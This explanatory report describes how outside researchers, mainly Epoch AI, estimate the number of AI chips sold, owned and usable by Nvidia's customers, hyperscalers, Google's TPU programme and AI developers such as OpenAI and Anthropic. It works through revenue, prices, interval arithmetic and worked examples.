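# How outsiders estimate the AI chips held by each cloud company and AI developer

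## What is being counted, and why it has to be estimated

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. AMD sells similar chips. Google has its own line, the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon has Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei has Ascend. Companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres to train new AI models and run existing ones for customers. The number of chips a company has limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve, so researchers and governments want to know it.

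Microsoft, Google (Alphabet), Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, own most of this computing power. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from both. None of the companies named here publishes a full inventory of its chips. They publish revenue, spending and sometimes electrical power, and outsiders estimate the number of chips from those figures.

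### One chip from foundry to developer

For an Nvidia GPU that OpenAI ends up using, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the processor dies and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS. TSMC discloses some of its packaging revenue and capacity, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses those disclosures to work out the packaging cost per chip. It relies on analysts for how TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers.

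Nvidia, which sells the packaged chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion out of a total of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises for $47.5 billion, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These figures are revenue from groups of customers, so they don't show how many chips Nvidia sold or what share went to each company.

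The buyer at this point is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds the chip into a machine and sells that machine. According to a 2023 estimate cited by You and colleagues, servers that Nvidia packaged itself made up only a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, points out that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to this first customer. A chip can therefore count as sold while the server maker still has it in stock.

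A hyperscaler such as Microsoft or Oracle then buys the server. The purchase counts towards its capital expenditure (capex), which is its total spending on long-lived assets. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers do not break out how much of their capex goes to AI chips. OpenAI, at the end of this chain, rents the servers. It has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), no other leading developer has disclosed its capacity over time. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. SpaceX, which took over the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), has come closest to disclosing an actual chip count. According to company statements, its Colossus 1 data centre contains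 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation and 30,000 of the later Blackwell generation.

Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google does not disclose how many it buys. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, but that figure also includes chips for other customers and networking equipment. AMD likewise reports combined revenue for its AI GPUs and ordinary server processors.

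### A common unit

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count misleads. Estimators therefore express a fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time and memory. To convert a fleet, one multiplies the number of chips of each type (n) by the peak 8-bit speed of that type (s), adds up the results and divides by the speed of the H100:

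H100e = (n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …) ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

Two fleets of a million chips each can differ in computing power by a factor of 3.5. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 does 1,299 trillion operations per second, or 0.66 times as many as an H100, so a million of them equal about 660,000 H100e.

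In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI defends the 8-bit standard by saying that companies now widely run models in 8-bit formats and that, as far as it understands, the major labs also train in them. Using another precision would seldom change the ratios between chips, because halving the bits per number usually doubles a chip's peak speed. Epoch still calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications.

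The H100e formula leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80, which helps with large models, yet each counts as one H100e. The formula also leaves out the links between chips, even though thousands of chips in one training run must exchange data constantly, and the software that makes a chip easy or hard to program. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions that rated speed may not match performance in practice. Training runs also reach only part of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilization. H100e is good enough for comparing the size of fleets, but a gap of 10% or 20% between fleets of different chips is weak evidence about which would finish the same job first.

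### Sold, owned, running and usable

A figure for "how many chips Google has" can refer to several totals. The examples below are Epoch's median estimates.

| Quantity | When a chip enters the count | End of 2025, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | The chipmaker books the revenue | About 20 million worldwide |
| Owned | Researchers assign the sale to a company | 4.98 million for Google |
| Running | The chip works in a data centre | 3.42 million for Google |
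| Usable by a developer | The developer can put work on it | 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.74 million for OpenAI |

The total for chips sold excludes Nvidia's unsold stock but includes chips that have since gone out of service. Epoch AI thinks these are few because most chips are recent. It assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, even where outside investors hold part of the data centre, and counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. Chips also take time to assemble and install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two.

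A developer's usable chips are those it can put to work, including idle ones, whether it owns them, rents them or gets them from a parent company. Ranking developers by usable chips gives a different order from ranking them by ownership. OpenAI owns almost no chips, since it rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Google owns more than anyone. But Google rents out many of its chips, some of them to Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. That leaves its AI lab, Google DeepMind, with slightly less than OpenAI, though the uncertainty is too wide to say which has more. Meta's fleet of about 2.3 million H100e also runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which leaves roughly a million for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic could use about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented, mainly from Amazon and Google.

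Adding the owners' totals to the users' totals counts many chips twice, because OpenAI, for example, uses chips that Oracle owns. A chip's user can also change while its owner stays the same. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own customers are harder to assign. Epoch AI counts them for Anthropic, which pays for the computing and books all the revenue, but not for OpenAI, which did neither before 2026. It estimates that including or excluding these chips may change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

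### How a model produces a 90% interval

Most of these figures are the middle of a range. Epoch produces the ranges with Monte Carlo models, which repeatedly draw random values for uncertain inputs. For example, its estimate for Google DeepMind depends on two inputs calculated in earlier steps of the model. The first is the size of Google's running fleet, which has a median of 3.42 million H100e and a 90% interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million, meaning that the model gives a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. The second is DeepMind's share of the fleet, which has a median of 46% and an interval of 32 to 67%.

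The computer draws a fleet size at random, with likelier values drawn more often. It draws a share the same way and multiplies the two. For example, a fleet of 3.0 million and a share of 50% give 1.5 million. The computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the products. Their median is 1.58 million. Epoch publishes the interval from 1.01 million to 2.55 million, which leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the products.

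Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range, 0.84 to 3.05 million. The simulated range is narrower because a very small fleet and a very small share seldom turn up in the same draw. For independent inputs of roughly this shape, the result can be checked by hand. The high end of the interval is 1.74 times the low end for the fleet and 2.09 times for the share. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.55 and 0.74, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.92, the logarithm of 2.5. The published interval, 1.01 to 2.55 million, has the same ratio. Knowing the size of Google's running fleet exactly would narrow the ratio for DeepMind only from 2.5 to 2.1, because most of the uncertainty is in how Google divides its chips.

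The inputs are partly judgement. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud in 2025, and Epoch had to guess how much of each half served DeepMind. For 2024 it had no such statement and called its figure for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess". A 90% interval of this kind reflects how sure the modellers are, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which is calculated from the sample size.

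One company may clearly hold more chips than another even when their estimated ranges overlap. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, and company A bought 20% of them and company B 15%. A then has 1.6 to 2.4 million and B has 1.2 to 1.8 million, but A has more than B whatever the total. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own ownership figures, because an error in Nvidia's total moves every customer's estimate in the same direction.

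### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates, in three linked datasets. The first, released on 8 January 2026, estimates sales by chip designer, model and quarter, along with the computing power, electricity and cost they imply, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The second, released on 6 April, divides those sales among the hyperscalers, xAI and Chinese customers as a group, with a sizeable remainder under "Other". The third, released on 9 September, estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI can use. The sales and ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but not the smaller in-house programmes of Meta and Microsoft. For most of the sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice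 the bottom. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium.

Anyone can download the data, read the code and follow the corrections, some of which are large. In January 2026 You and colleagues revised their assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs, and their estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while their estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. In April Epoch AI removed roughly a million H100e, about 5% of its world total, after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other".

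Two smaller public efforts use other methods. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from an investor's newsletter, counts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and separates those in service from those still being installed or only announced. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from supply chain bottlenecks and projects a world stock of 100 million H100e by December 2027.

Much of the underlying evidence comes from firms that sell their research to clients and publish only parts of it, so outsiders can rarely retrace how the numbers were derived. The market-research firm Omdia has estimated how many Nvidia chips each hyperscaler bought in 2024, for example 485,000 for Microsoft. SemiAnalysis, which specialises in semiconductors, has published some chip prices and a chart of Trainium production. The chart shows growth but not absolute volumes, and You and colleagues had to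 measure the image to recover the growth rates. Among bank analysts, Morgan Stanley inferred Trainium2 output from Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging capacity, HSBC estimated the price of Nvidia's server racks, and UBS estimated Broadcom's profit margin on custom chips.

Epoch AI relies heavily on these fragments and warns that its work is no substitute for the paid research. For example, it says its starting values for the hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales come from Omdia and analysts at Bloomberg, so agreement between its ownership figures and theirs adds little independent confirmation.

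## From chipmakers' revenue to numbers of chips

Most counts of Nvidia chips come from a division: what Nvidia earned from AI chips, over the average price of one chip. Nvidia publishes neither number. Its reported revenue covers more than chips, and it has no public price list. Epoch AI's *Methodology* works towards both numbers in steps, which anyone can repeat when Nvidia reports a new quarter. For each generation of chip, the calculation is:

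GPUs sold = (data-centre revenue − networking − software and cloud services) × the generation's share of sales ÷ its average selling price

### Isolating the revenue from chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Part of this revenue comes from networking, the switches and cables that connect chips. Nvidia calls the rest "compute", which has made up between 80% and 90% of the total in recent years. Compute includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

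The hardware includes some processors that are not GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), sales of its Grace CPU exceeded $5 billion in the twelve months to July 2026. When a Grace is sold in the same system as GPUs, the system's price includes it, so dividing revenue by price still works. But Nvidia now also sells its newer Vera CPU on its own, and it expects CPU revenue to more than double in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Estimators will have to subtract sales of these standalone CPUs too.

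Separating networking revenue from compute revenue became harder in 2026, when Nvidia replaced its five reporting segments with two, data centre and edge computing, and began dividing data-centre revenue by type of customer (Our World in Data, 2026). Nvidia gave both the old and new breakdowns for the quarter to April 2026. For the following quarter, it told investors that networking revenue had grown by 18% from the previous quarter's $14.8 billion. This puts networking at about $17.5 billion and leaves roughly $71.5 billion of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue for compute.

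### Splitting it by generation

Nvidia does not regularly break down its sales by chip, so Epoch estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls. Hopper, which includes the H100 and the later H200, was the main generation in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell followed, first with the B200 and then the B300. Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell sales for the quarter ending in January 2025, about a third of its compute revenue. It said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. By the quarter ending in October 2025, the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

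Some products are too poorly documented to estimate separately. Epoch groups the H200 with the H100 and assumes zero sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, so its model counts any revenue Nvidia earned from L40s as H100 sales.

### What a chip sells for

Estimating the average selling price takes the most judgement. For Hopper, the best evidence comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China. That is $25,000 each, although both numbers look rounded. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000 that September, after a price cut.

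Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. HSBC estimated a price of $2.6 million for the version with B200s, and SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 to $3.5 million. Those estimates work out to between $36,000 and $49,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that supply parts. Epoch therefore uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU.

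Epoch also estimates a chip's price from its manufacturing cost. It estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75 to 80%, the price is between $25,000 and $32,000. Epoch trusts this estimate less because the margin on the B200 is unknown. The method is more useful for estimating the price difference between two similar chips. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia $1,500, which adds $6,000 to the price at a 75% margin. HSBC's rack prices also rise by about 15% from one version to the other.

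Epoch's resulting ranges for the average price per GPU are:

| Chip | Year of sale | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (the generation before Hopper) | 2022–2023 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000 | $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000 | $32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 | $30,000 |
| B200, in systems with Grace CPUs | from late 2024 | $33,000 | $42,000 |
| B300, in systems with Grace CPUs | from mid-2025 | $38,000 | $49,000 |

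### A worked example: the quarter to April 2026

Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, with $60.4 billion from compute and $14.8 billion from networking. Subtracting 3% of compute revenue for software and cloud services leaves $58.6 billion.

The example assumes that the B300 brought in two-thirds of this, its share of Blackwell sales in October 2025, and the B200 the rest. Leaving out Hopper should change little, since The Decoder reported in January that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. With prices from the middle of Epoch's ranges, the count is:

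- B300: $39.1 billion ÷ $43,000 = about 910,000 GPUs
- B200: $19.5 billion ÷ $37,000 = about 530,000 GPUs

Together that is 1.44 million GPUs in three months. Raising or lowering both prices by 15% gives:

| Prices | B300 | B200 | GPUs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% lower | $36,550 | $31,450 | 1.69 million |
| Middle of the range | $43,000 | $37,000 | 1.44 million |
| 15% higher | $49,450 | $42,550 | 1.25 million |

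Prices 15% lower raise the count by 18%, and prices 15% higher reduce it by 13%. Epoch's price range for the B300 extends about 15% on either side of its midpoint. One quarter's count can therefore be wrong by a couple of hundred thousand chips, even though Nvidia reports its revenue to the nearest million dollars. The split between generations matters much less here. If every chip had been a B300, the total would be 1.36 million, or 5% lower.

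Epoch derived these prices from evidence up to 2025. They are still reasonable for 2026 because Nvidia has honoured the prices in existing orders while absorbing higher component costs, as Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, and estimates that use the old prices after that will probably overstate the number of chips.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, already raises this problem. It brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but Epoch's published price ranges stop at the B300. Nvidia puts its potential sales per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. Rubin hardware evidently costs more per gigawatt, but the $40 billion also covers CPUs, networking and a separate type of AI chip, so outsiders can't work out a price per GPU from it.

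### Nvidia's own unit counts

Huang also presented a slide showing 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, excluding China. Each Blackwell package contains two processor dies, and the slide's small print shows that Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, so an NVL72 rack would count as 144 GPUs instead of 72. Buyers, analysts and Epoch count packages, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. Epoch's estimates imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue by that date, which would be less than $17,000 for each of 6 million GPUs. That is far below any reported price, which confirms that the lower count is the comparable one.

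Epoch's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the same period. The sum, 6.84 million, is within 3% of Nvidia's 7 million, but the Blackwell count is 15% too low. Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell shortfall, because 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than Nvidia's 6 million.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Its 300,000 surplus Hopper GPUs represent about $9 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly half of the 460,000 that are missing. To explain the rest, Blackwell prices would have to be lower than Epoch assumes, or cheaper versions of the chip would have to make up more of the sales. Epoch considers all of these explanations possible and has not resolved the gap.

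The Hopper figures do not match exactly either. Epoch's split of compute revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, compared with Huang's $100 billion. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the 4 million disclosed. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Epoch prefers a price closer to $30,000 and suggests that some of the extra revenue came from server parts or L40s.

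The near match for Hopper is also partly due to adjustment. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. Blackwell is therefore the better test of the method, and its 15% error is a fair guide to how far off the method can be.

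These disclosures run only to October 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $334 billion over the next four quarters, up from $309 billion over the 45 months before, according to its table of quarterly revenue and its November 2026 results. So more than half of its data-centre revenue since early 2022 came after the last date for which anyone can compare a chip count with Nvidia's own.

### Dates, racks and unsold stock

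Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so a count for the end of 2025 has to split the quarter that ran from 27 October 2025 to 25 January 2026. Epoch AI does this by assuming that chips sold at a constant rate within each quarter. Of the 91 days in the October-to-January quarter, 25 fell in January, so Epoch AI assigns 27% of its sales to 2026. Counting the whole quarter as 2025 would put $17 billion of data-centre revenue, or about 330,000 GPUs at the prices in the worked example, in the wrong year. The constant rate is a simplification, because when sales are growing, more of them come towards the end of a quarter.

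Quarters can also differ in length. Nvidia's quarter ending in January 2027 has an extra week, as Tom's Hardware notes. The company's revenue forecast of $130 billion for that quarter is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue but only about 4% higher per week.

Prices cause a similar problem when they refer to a whole server. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the complete server about $270,000. Most buyers got their servers from other companies, so Nvidia received only the price of the GPUs. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the server price per GPU would undercount the chips by more than a quarter. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each rack of B300s, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but that price included networking, which Nvidia books separately. A reported price of $60,000 to $70,000 for a "GB200" is for a module with two GPUs,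 so treating it as the price of one GPU would halve the estimated number of chips.

Nvidia also holds unsold chips. It reported inventories of $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026 and $25.8 billion three months later. They rose to $32 billion by the end of July as the company prepared to launch Rubin. The revenue method leaves these chips out, but an estimate based on factory output would include them, so the two methods can give different counts even if both are accurate.

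Nvidia records its inventory at cost, which is about a quarter of the selling price, and the total includes parts and unfinished products. Dividing that total by selling prices would therefore not give the number of unsold chips. The products Nvidia sold in the quarter to April cost it $20.5 billion, so the January inventory would have been enough for about another three months of sales if it had consisted entirely of finished products. Some of it was unfinished, so the number of unsold chips must have been smaller.

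### AMD's Instinct GPUs

The number of Instinct GPUs, AMD's AI chips, is harder to estimate because AMD's data-centre revenue also includes server processors, so even the figure for Instinct revenue is partly a guess. Epoch AI relies on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It estimates the other quarters by assuming that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 30% at the start of 2024 to 47% at the end.

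The estimates for 2025 are less precise. Epoch estimates Instinct revenue at $0.8 to $1.3 billion in the second quarter, when US export controls blocked sales of a chip designed for China and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Its estimate for the third quarter, when AMD introduced the MI350 series, is $1.7 to $2.4 billion.

AMD's prices vary more between generations than Nvidia's recent prices do. Epoch uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip of 2024. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for each one. Epoch uses $22,000 to $25,000 for the MI350X and $25,000 to $30,000 for the faster MI355X.

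The MI300A needs separate treatment because AMD designed it more for scientific computing than for AI. About 44,500 of them went into El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and AMD delivered most of these in the second and third quarters of 2024. From the machine's cost, Epoch infers a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip, or about $300 million in total. Dividing that revenue by $12,000, a typical price for an MI300X, would give only 25,000 chips. The El Capitan chips belong to a government laboratory, so they don't count toward the fleets of cloud companies or AI developers.

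Subtracting this $300 million from AMD's $5 billion in 2024 leaves $4.7 billion. If all of it came from MI300Xs at $12,000 each, AMD sold about 390,000 of them. The figure would be 470,000 at $10,000 each and 310,000 at $15,000. These estimates are rough because AMD disclosed only that this revenue exceeded $5 billion, and it also sold small numbers of other models.

For 2025, the estimate depends as much on the mix of chip generations as on the price of any one chip. Revenue of $2 billion in a quarter would correspond to about 167,000 MI300Xs at $12,000 each, or half as many MI350Xs at $24,000. Epoch has to infer the mix from launch dates, reports of deployments and AMD's comments, so its AMD counts are least reliable when one generation is replacing another. The error is smaller when chips are counted in H100e, because the more expensive chips are also faster.

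### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's later figure of about 20 million, for the end of 2025, includes more than 10 million sold that year.

Much of the difference comes from the dates the two figures cover. When the dataset launched, Nvidia had not yet reported its results for the quarter to 25 January, and the revenue data in Epoch's model ended in October 2025. At the prices in the worked example, Nvidia sold about 880,000 Blackwell GPUs between then and the end of December. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so these sales add roughly 2.2 million H100e. The launch total also left out some of the other designers' sales from late in the year.

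Revisions to the model account for some of the rest. The January revision to the estimate of Google's TPUs raised the total. But in March, after Amazon disclosed a figure, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowered the total by about 0.7 million H100e. Epoch has since added the Chinese designer Cambricon, whose sales through 2025 come to only about 35,000 H100e. Epoch thinks the chips it still leaves out, including those of Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

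Epoch's newest world total runs only to the end of 2025, but we can extend it roughly using Nvidia's revenue. From 1 January to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned about $210 billion from compute other than Rubin, assuming that networking stayed at a fifth of data-centre revenue in the last of those quarters. At $41,000 to $43,000 per GPU, and with the same 3% deduction, that is about 5 million Blackwell GPUs, or 12 to 13 million H100e. Added to Epoch's 20 million, this suggests that world sales had passed 30 million H100e by late October, even without counting Rubin or any of the year's chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. If the assumed price is 15% too high or too low, Nvidia's contribution changes by about 2 million H100e.

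## Custom chips and the count from factory supply

The figure of 30 million H100e leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon added in 2026. Both companies design their own chips and then use them or rent them out through their clouds, so TPUs and Trainiums have no open-market price. The price Google pays Broadcom is also private. Outsiders estimate a price from the cost of the parts, or wait for the company to disclose a chip count. They can also calculate from factory capacity how many chips TSMC and the memory makers could have produced.

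### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs. Its executives have said that XPUs make up roughly 65 to 70% of its AI semiconductor revenue and networking products make up the rest. Epoch AI applies that share to the $12.2 billion Broadcom earned from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024 and gets $8 to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's two main XPU customers that year were Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. That leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

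In fiscal 2025, Broadcom's AI revenue reached $20 billion, including about $13 billion from XPUs. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for $12 to $13 billion of the XPU revenue. One method scales up Google's 2024 TPU spending by the growth in its capex, about 75%. Another uses analysts' estimates that Google accounted for around 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue. The results agree, but the first method assumes that TPU spending grew exactly as fast as Google's total capex. Broadcom's XPU revenue provides a firmer upper limit, because it includes sales to all customers and Google can't have spent more than that on TPUs.

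### From spending to a number of TPUs

The next step is to estimate what each generation of TPU costs Broadcom to make. Epoch adds up the processor die, the HBM, the CoWoS packaging and the remaining parts and work, such as power delivery, the circuit board and testing. The cost of the die depends on TSMC's price per wafer, the size of the die and the share of dies that work. Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after manufacturing costs, then gives the price:

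price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a margin of 60%, roughly the margin Epoch assumes. At 50% the price would be $10,000, and at 65% about $14,300. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on XPUs, but UBS estimated it at 55%. In March 2026 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50% and said the AI business's margin would be fairly consistent with that of the company's other semiconductors, which Epoch reads as 60 to 65%.

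| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Median price to Google | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–$1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–$2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–$1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–$5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

The price of the v7 is the most disputed. One research firm's prices for the three older chips nearly match Epoch's, but it put the v7 at $8,000. The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would imply 50% more v7s than at $12,000.

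Epoch estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2024 and about as many in 2025. Its spending on them grew by around 70% between those years, so the average price must have risen from about $3,600 to about $6,250.

### Why the mix of generations matters

Broadcom's revenue doesn't show which TPUs Google bought. Epoch infers the mix from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with experts, and a mistake in the mix affects the estimate of computing power more than the estimate of chip numbers. Suppose an older chip costs $3,000 and a newer one costs $4,000 but is three times as fast. A $12 million order buys 4,000 of the older chip or 3,000 of the newer one. If Google bought the older chip, an estimator who assumes it bought the newer one gets a count that is 25% too low and a total computing power that is 125% too high.

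Epoch made a correction of this kind in January 2026, when it revised its TPU model. Google's production lines switch quickly from one TPU to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. After hearing from experts, Epoch therefore assumed that v5e production started earlier and stopped by the end of 2024, and that the v6e was dominant by early 2025. The revision raised its estimate of computing power by 36%, but raised the estimated number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%.

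Together, the three increases mean that the average TPU in the model became 29% faster and about 2% cheaper. Newer generations usually cost more, but Epoch also lowered the top of its range for Broadcom's margin, which reduced its price estimates.

The mix of TPUs kept changing in 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, so the average per TPU rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. A v7 counts as 2.3, so some of the chips were probably faster than the v7, although rounding could also explain the difference. Broadcom did begin production shipments of Google's next TPU, the v8i, in the quarter ending 2 August, according to Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

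Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for that quarter and forecast $21.7 billion for the next. According to Millward, XPUs made up 73% of that quarter's AI revenue, or $12.2 billion. That is about as much in three months as Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion of the $12.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion for other custom chips. One of these is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, which also began shipping that quarter. For 2024, Epoch could isolate Google's spending by subtracting a figure Meta had disclosed, but Broadcom now has six XPU customers, and another company also buys TPUs.

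### Anthropic's TPUs

Before 2026, every TPU belonged to Google, and outside users rented them. Anthropic then placed $21 billion of orders for v7s with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. In March, Tan spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU computing for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch converts that power into chips as follows:

- One v7 has a rated power of 960 watts.
- Multiplying by 1.7, to cover the rest of the server and network equipment, gives 1,632 watts, or roughly 1,700.
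- 1 gigawatt ÷ 1,700 watts = about 590,000 chips, which Epoch rounds to 600,000.

The result depends on what Tan meant by a gigawatt. Epoch assumes he meant IT power. The number of chips would be lower if he included cooling and other building loads, and slightly more than a million if he counted only the chips' own power.

At $12,000 per chip, the $21 billion in orders would cover 1.75 million v7s, which would need about 3 gigawatts. If the orders instead cover only the 600,000 chips in 1 gigawatt, Anthropic is paying $35,000 for each. The orders most likely include networking and other equipment, or chips beyond the first gigawatt.

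A later forecast by Tan supports this. According to Millward, he expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years for about 30 gigawatts of data centres, which is less than $12 billion per gigawatt, including networking chips. The comparison is loose because much of that money will pay for chips newer than the v7, but it suggests that gigawatts are a better guide than order value to Anthropic's chip count.

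In the quarter to 2 August, Broadcom supplied the v7 "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", according to the earnings call transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Broadcom has not said how it divided the chips between the two. It hopes to speed up deliveries to both, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*. Tan warned that memory shortages and unfinished data-centre buildings could delay the use of delivered chips.

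Epoch expected Anthropic's gigawatt to take 10 to 20% of the year's TPUs, based on forecasts of more than 4 million for 2026. Those forecasts now look high. Even 800,000 TPUs a quarter would total only 3.2 million, and You's figures imply fewer than 500,000 for the second quarter. Anthropic's 600,000 would be nearly a fifth of 3.2 million.

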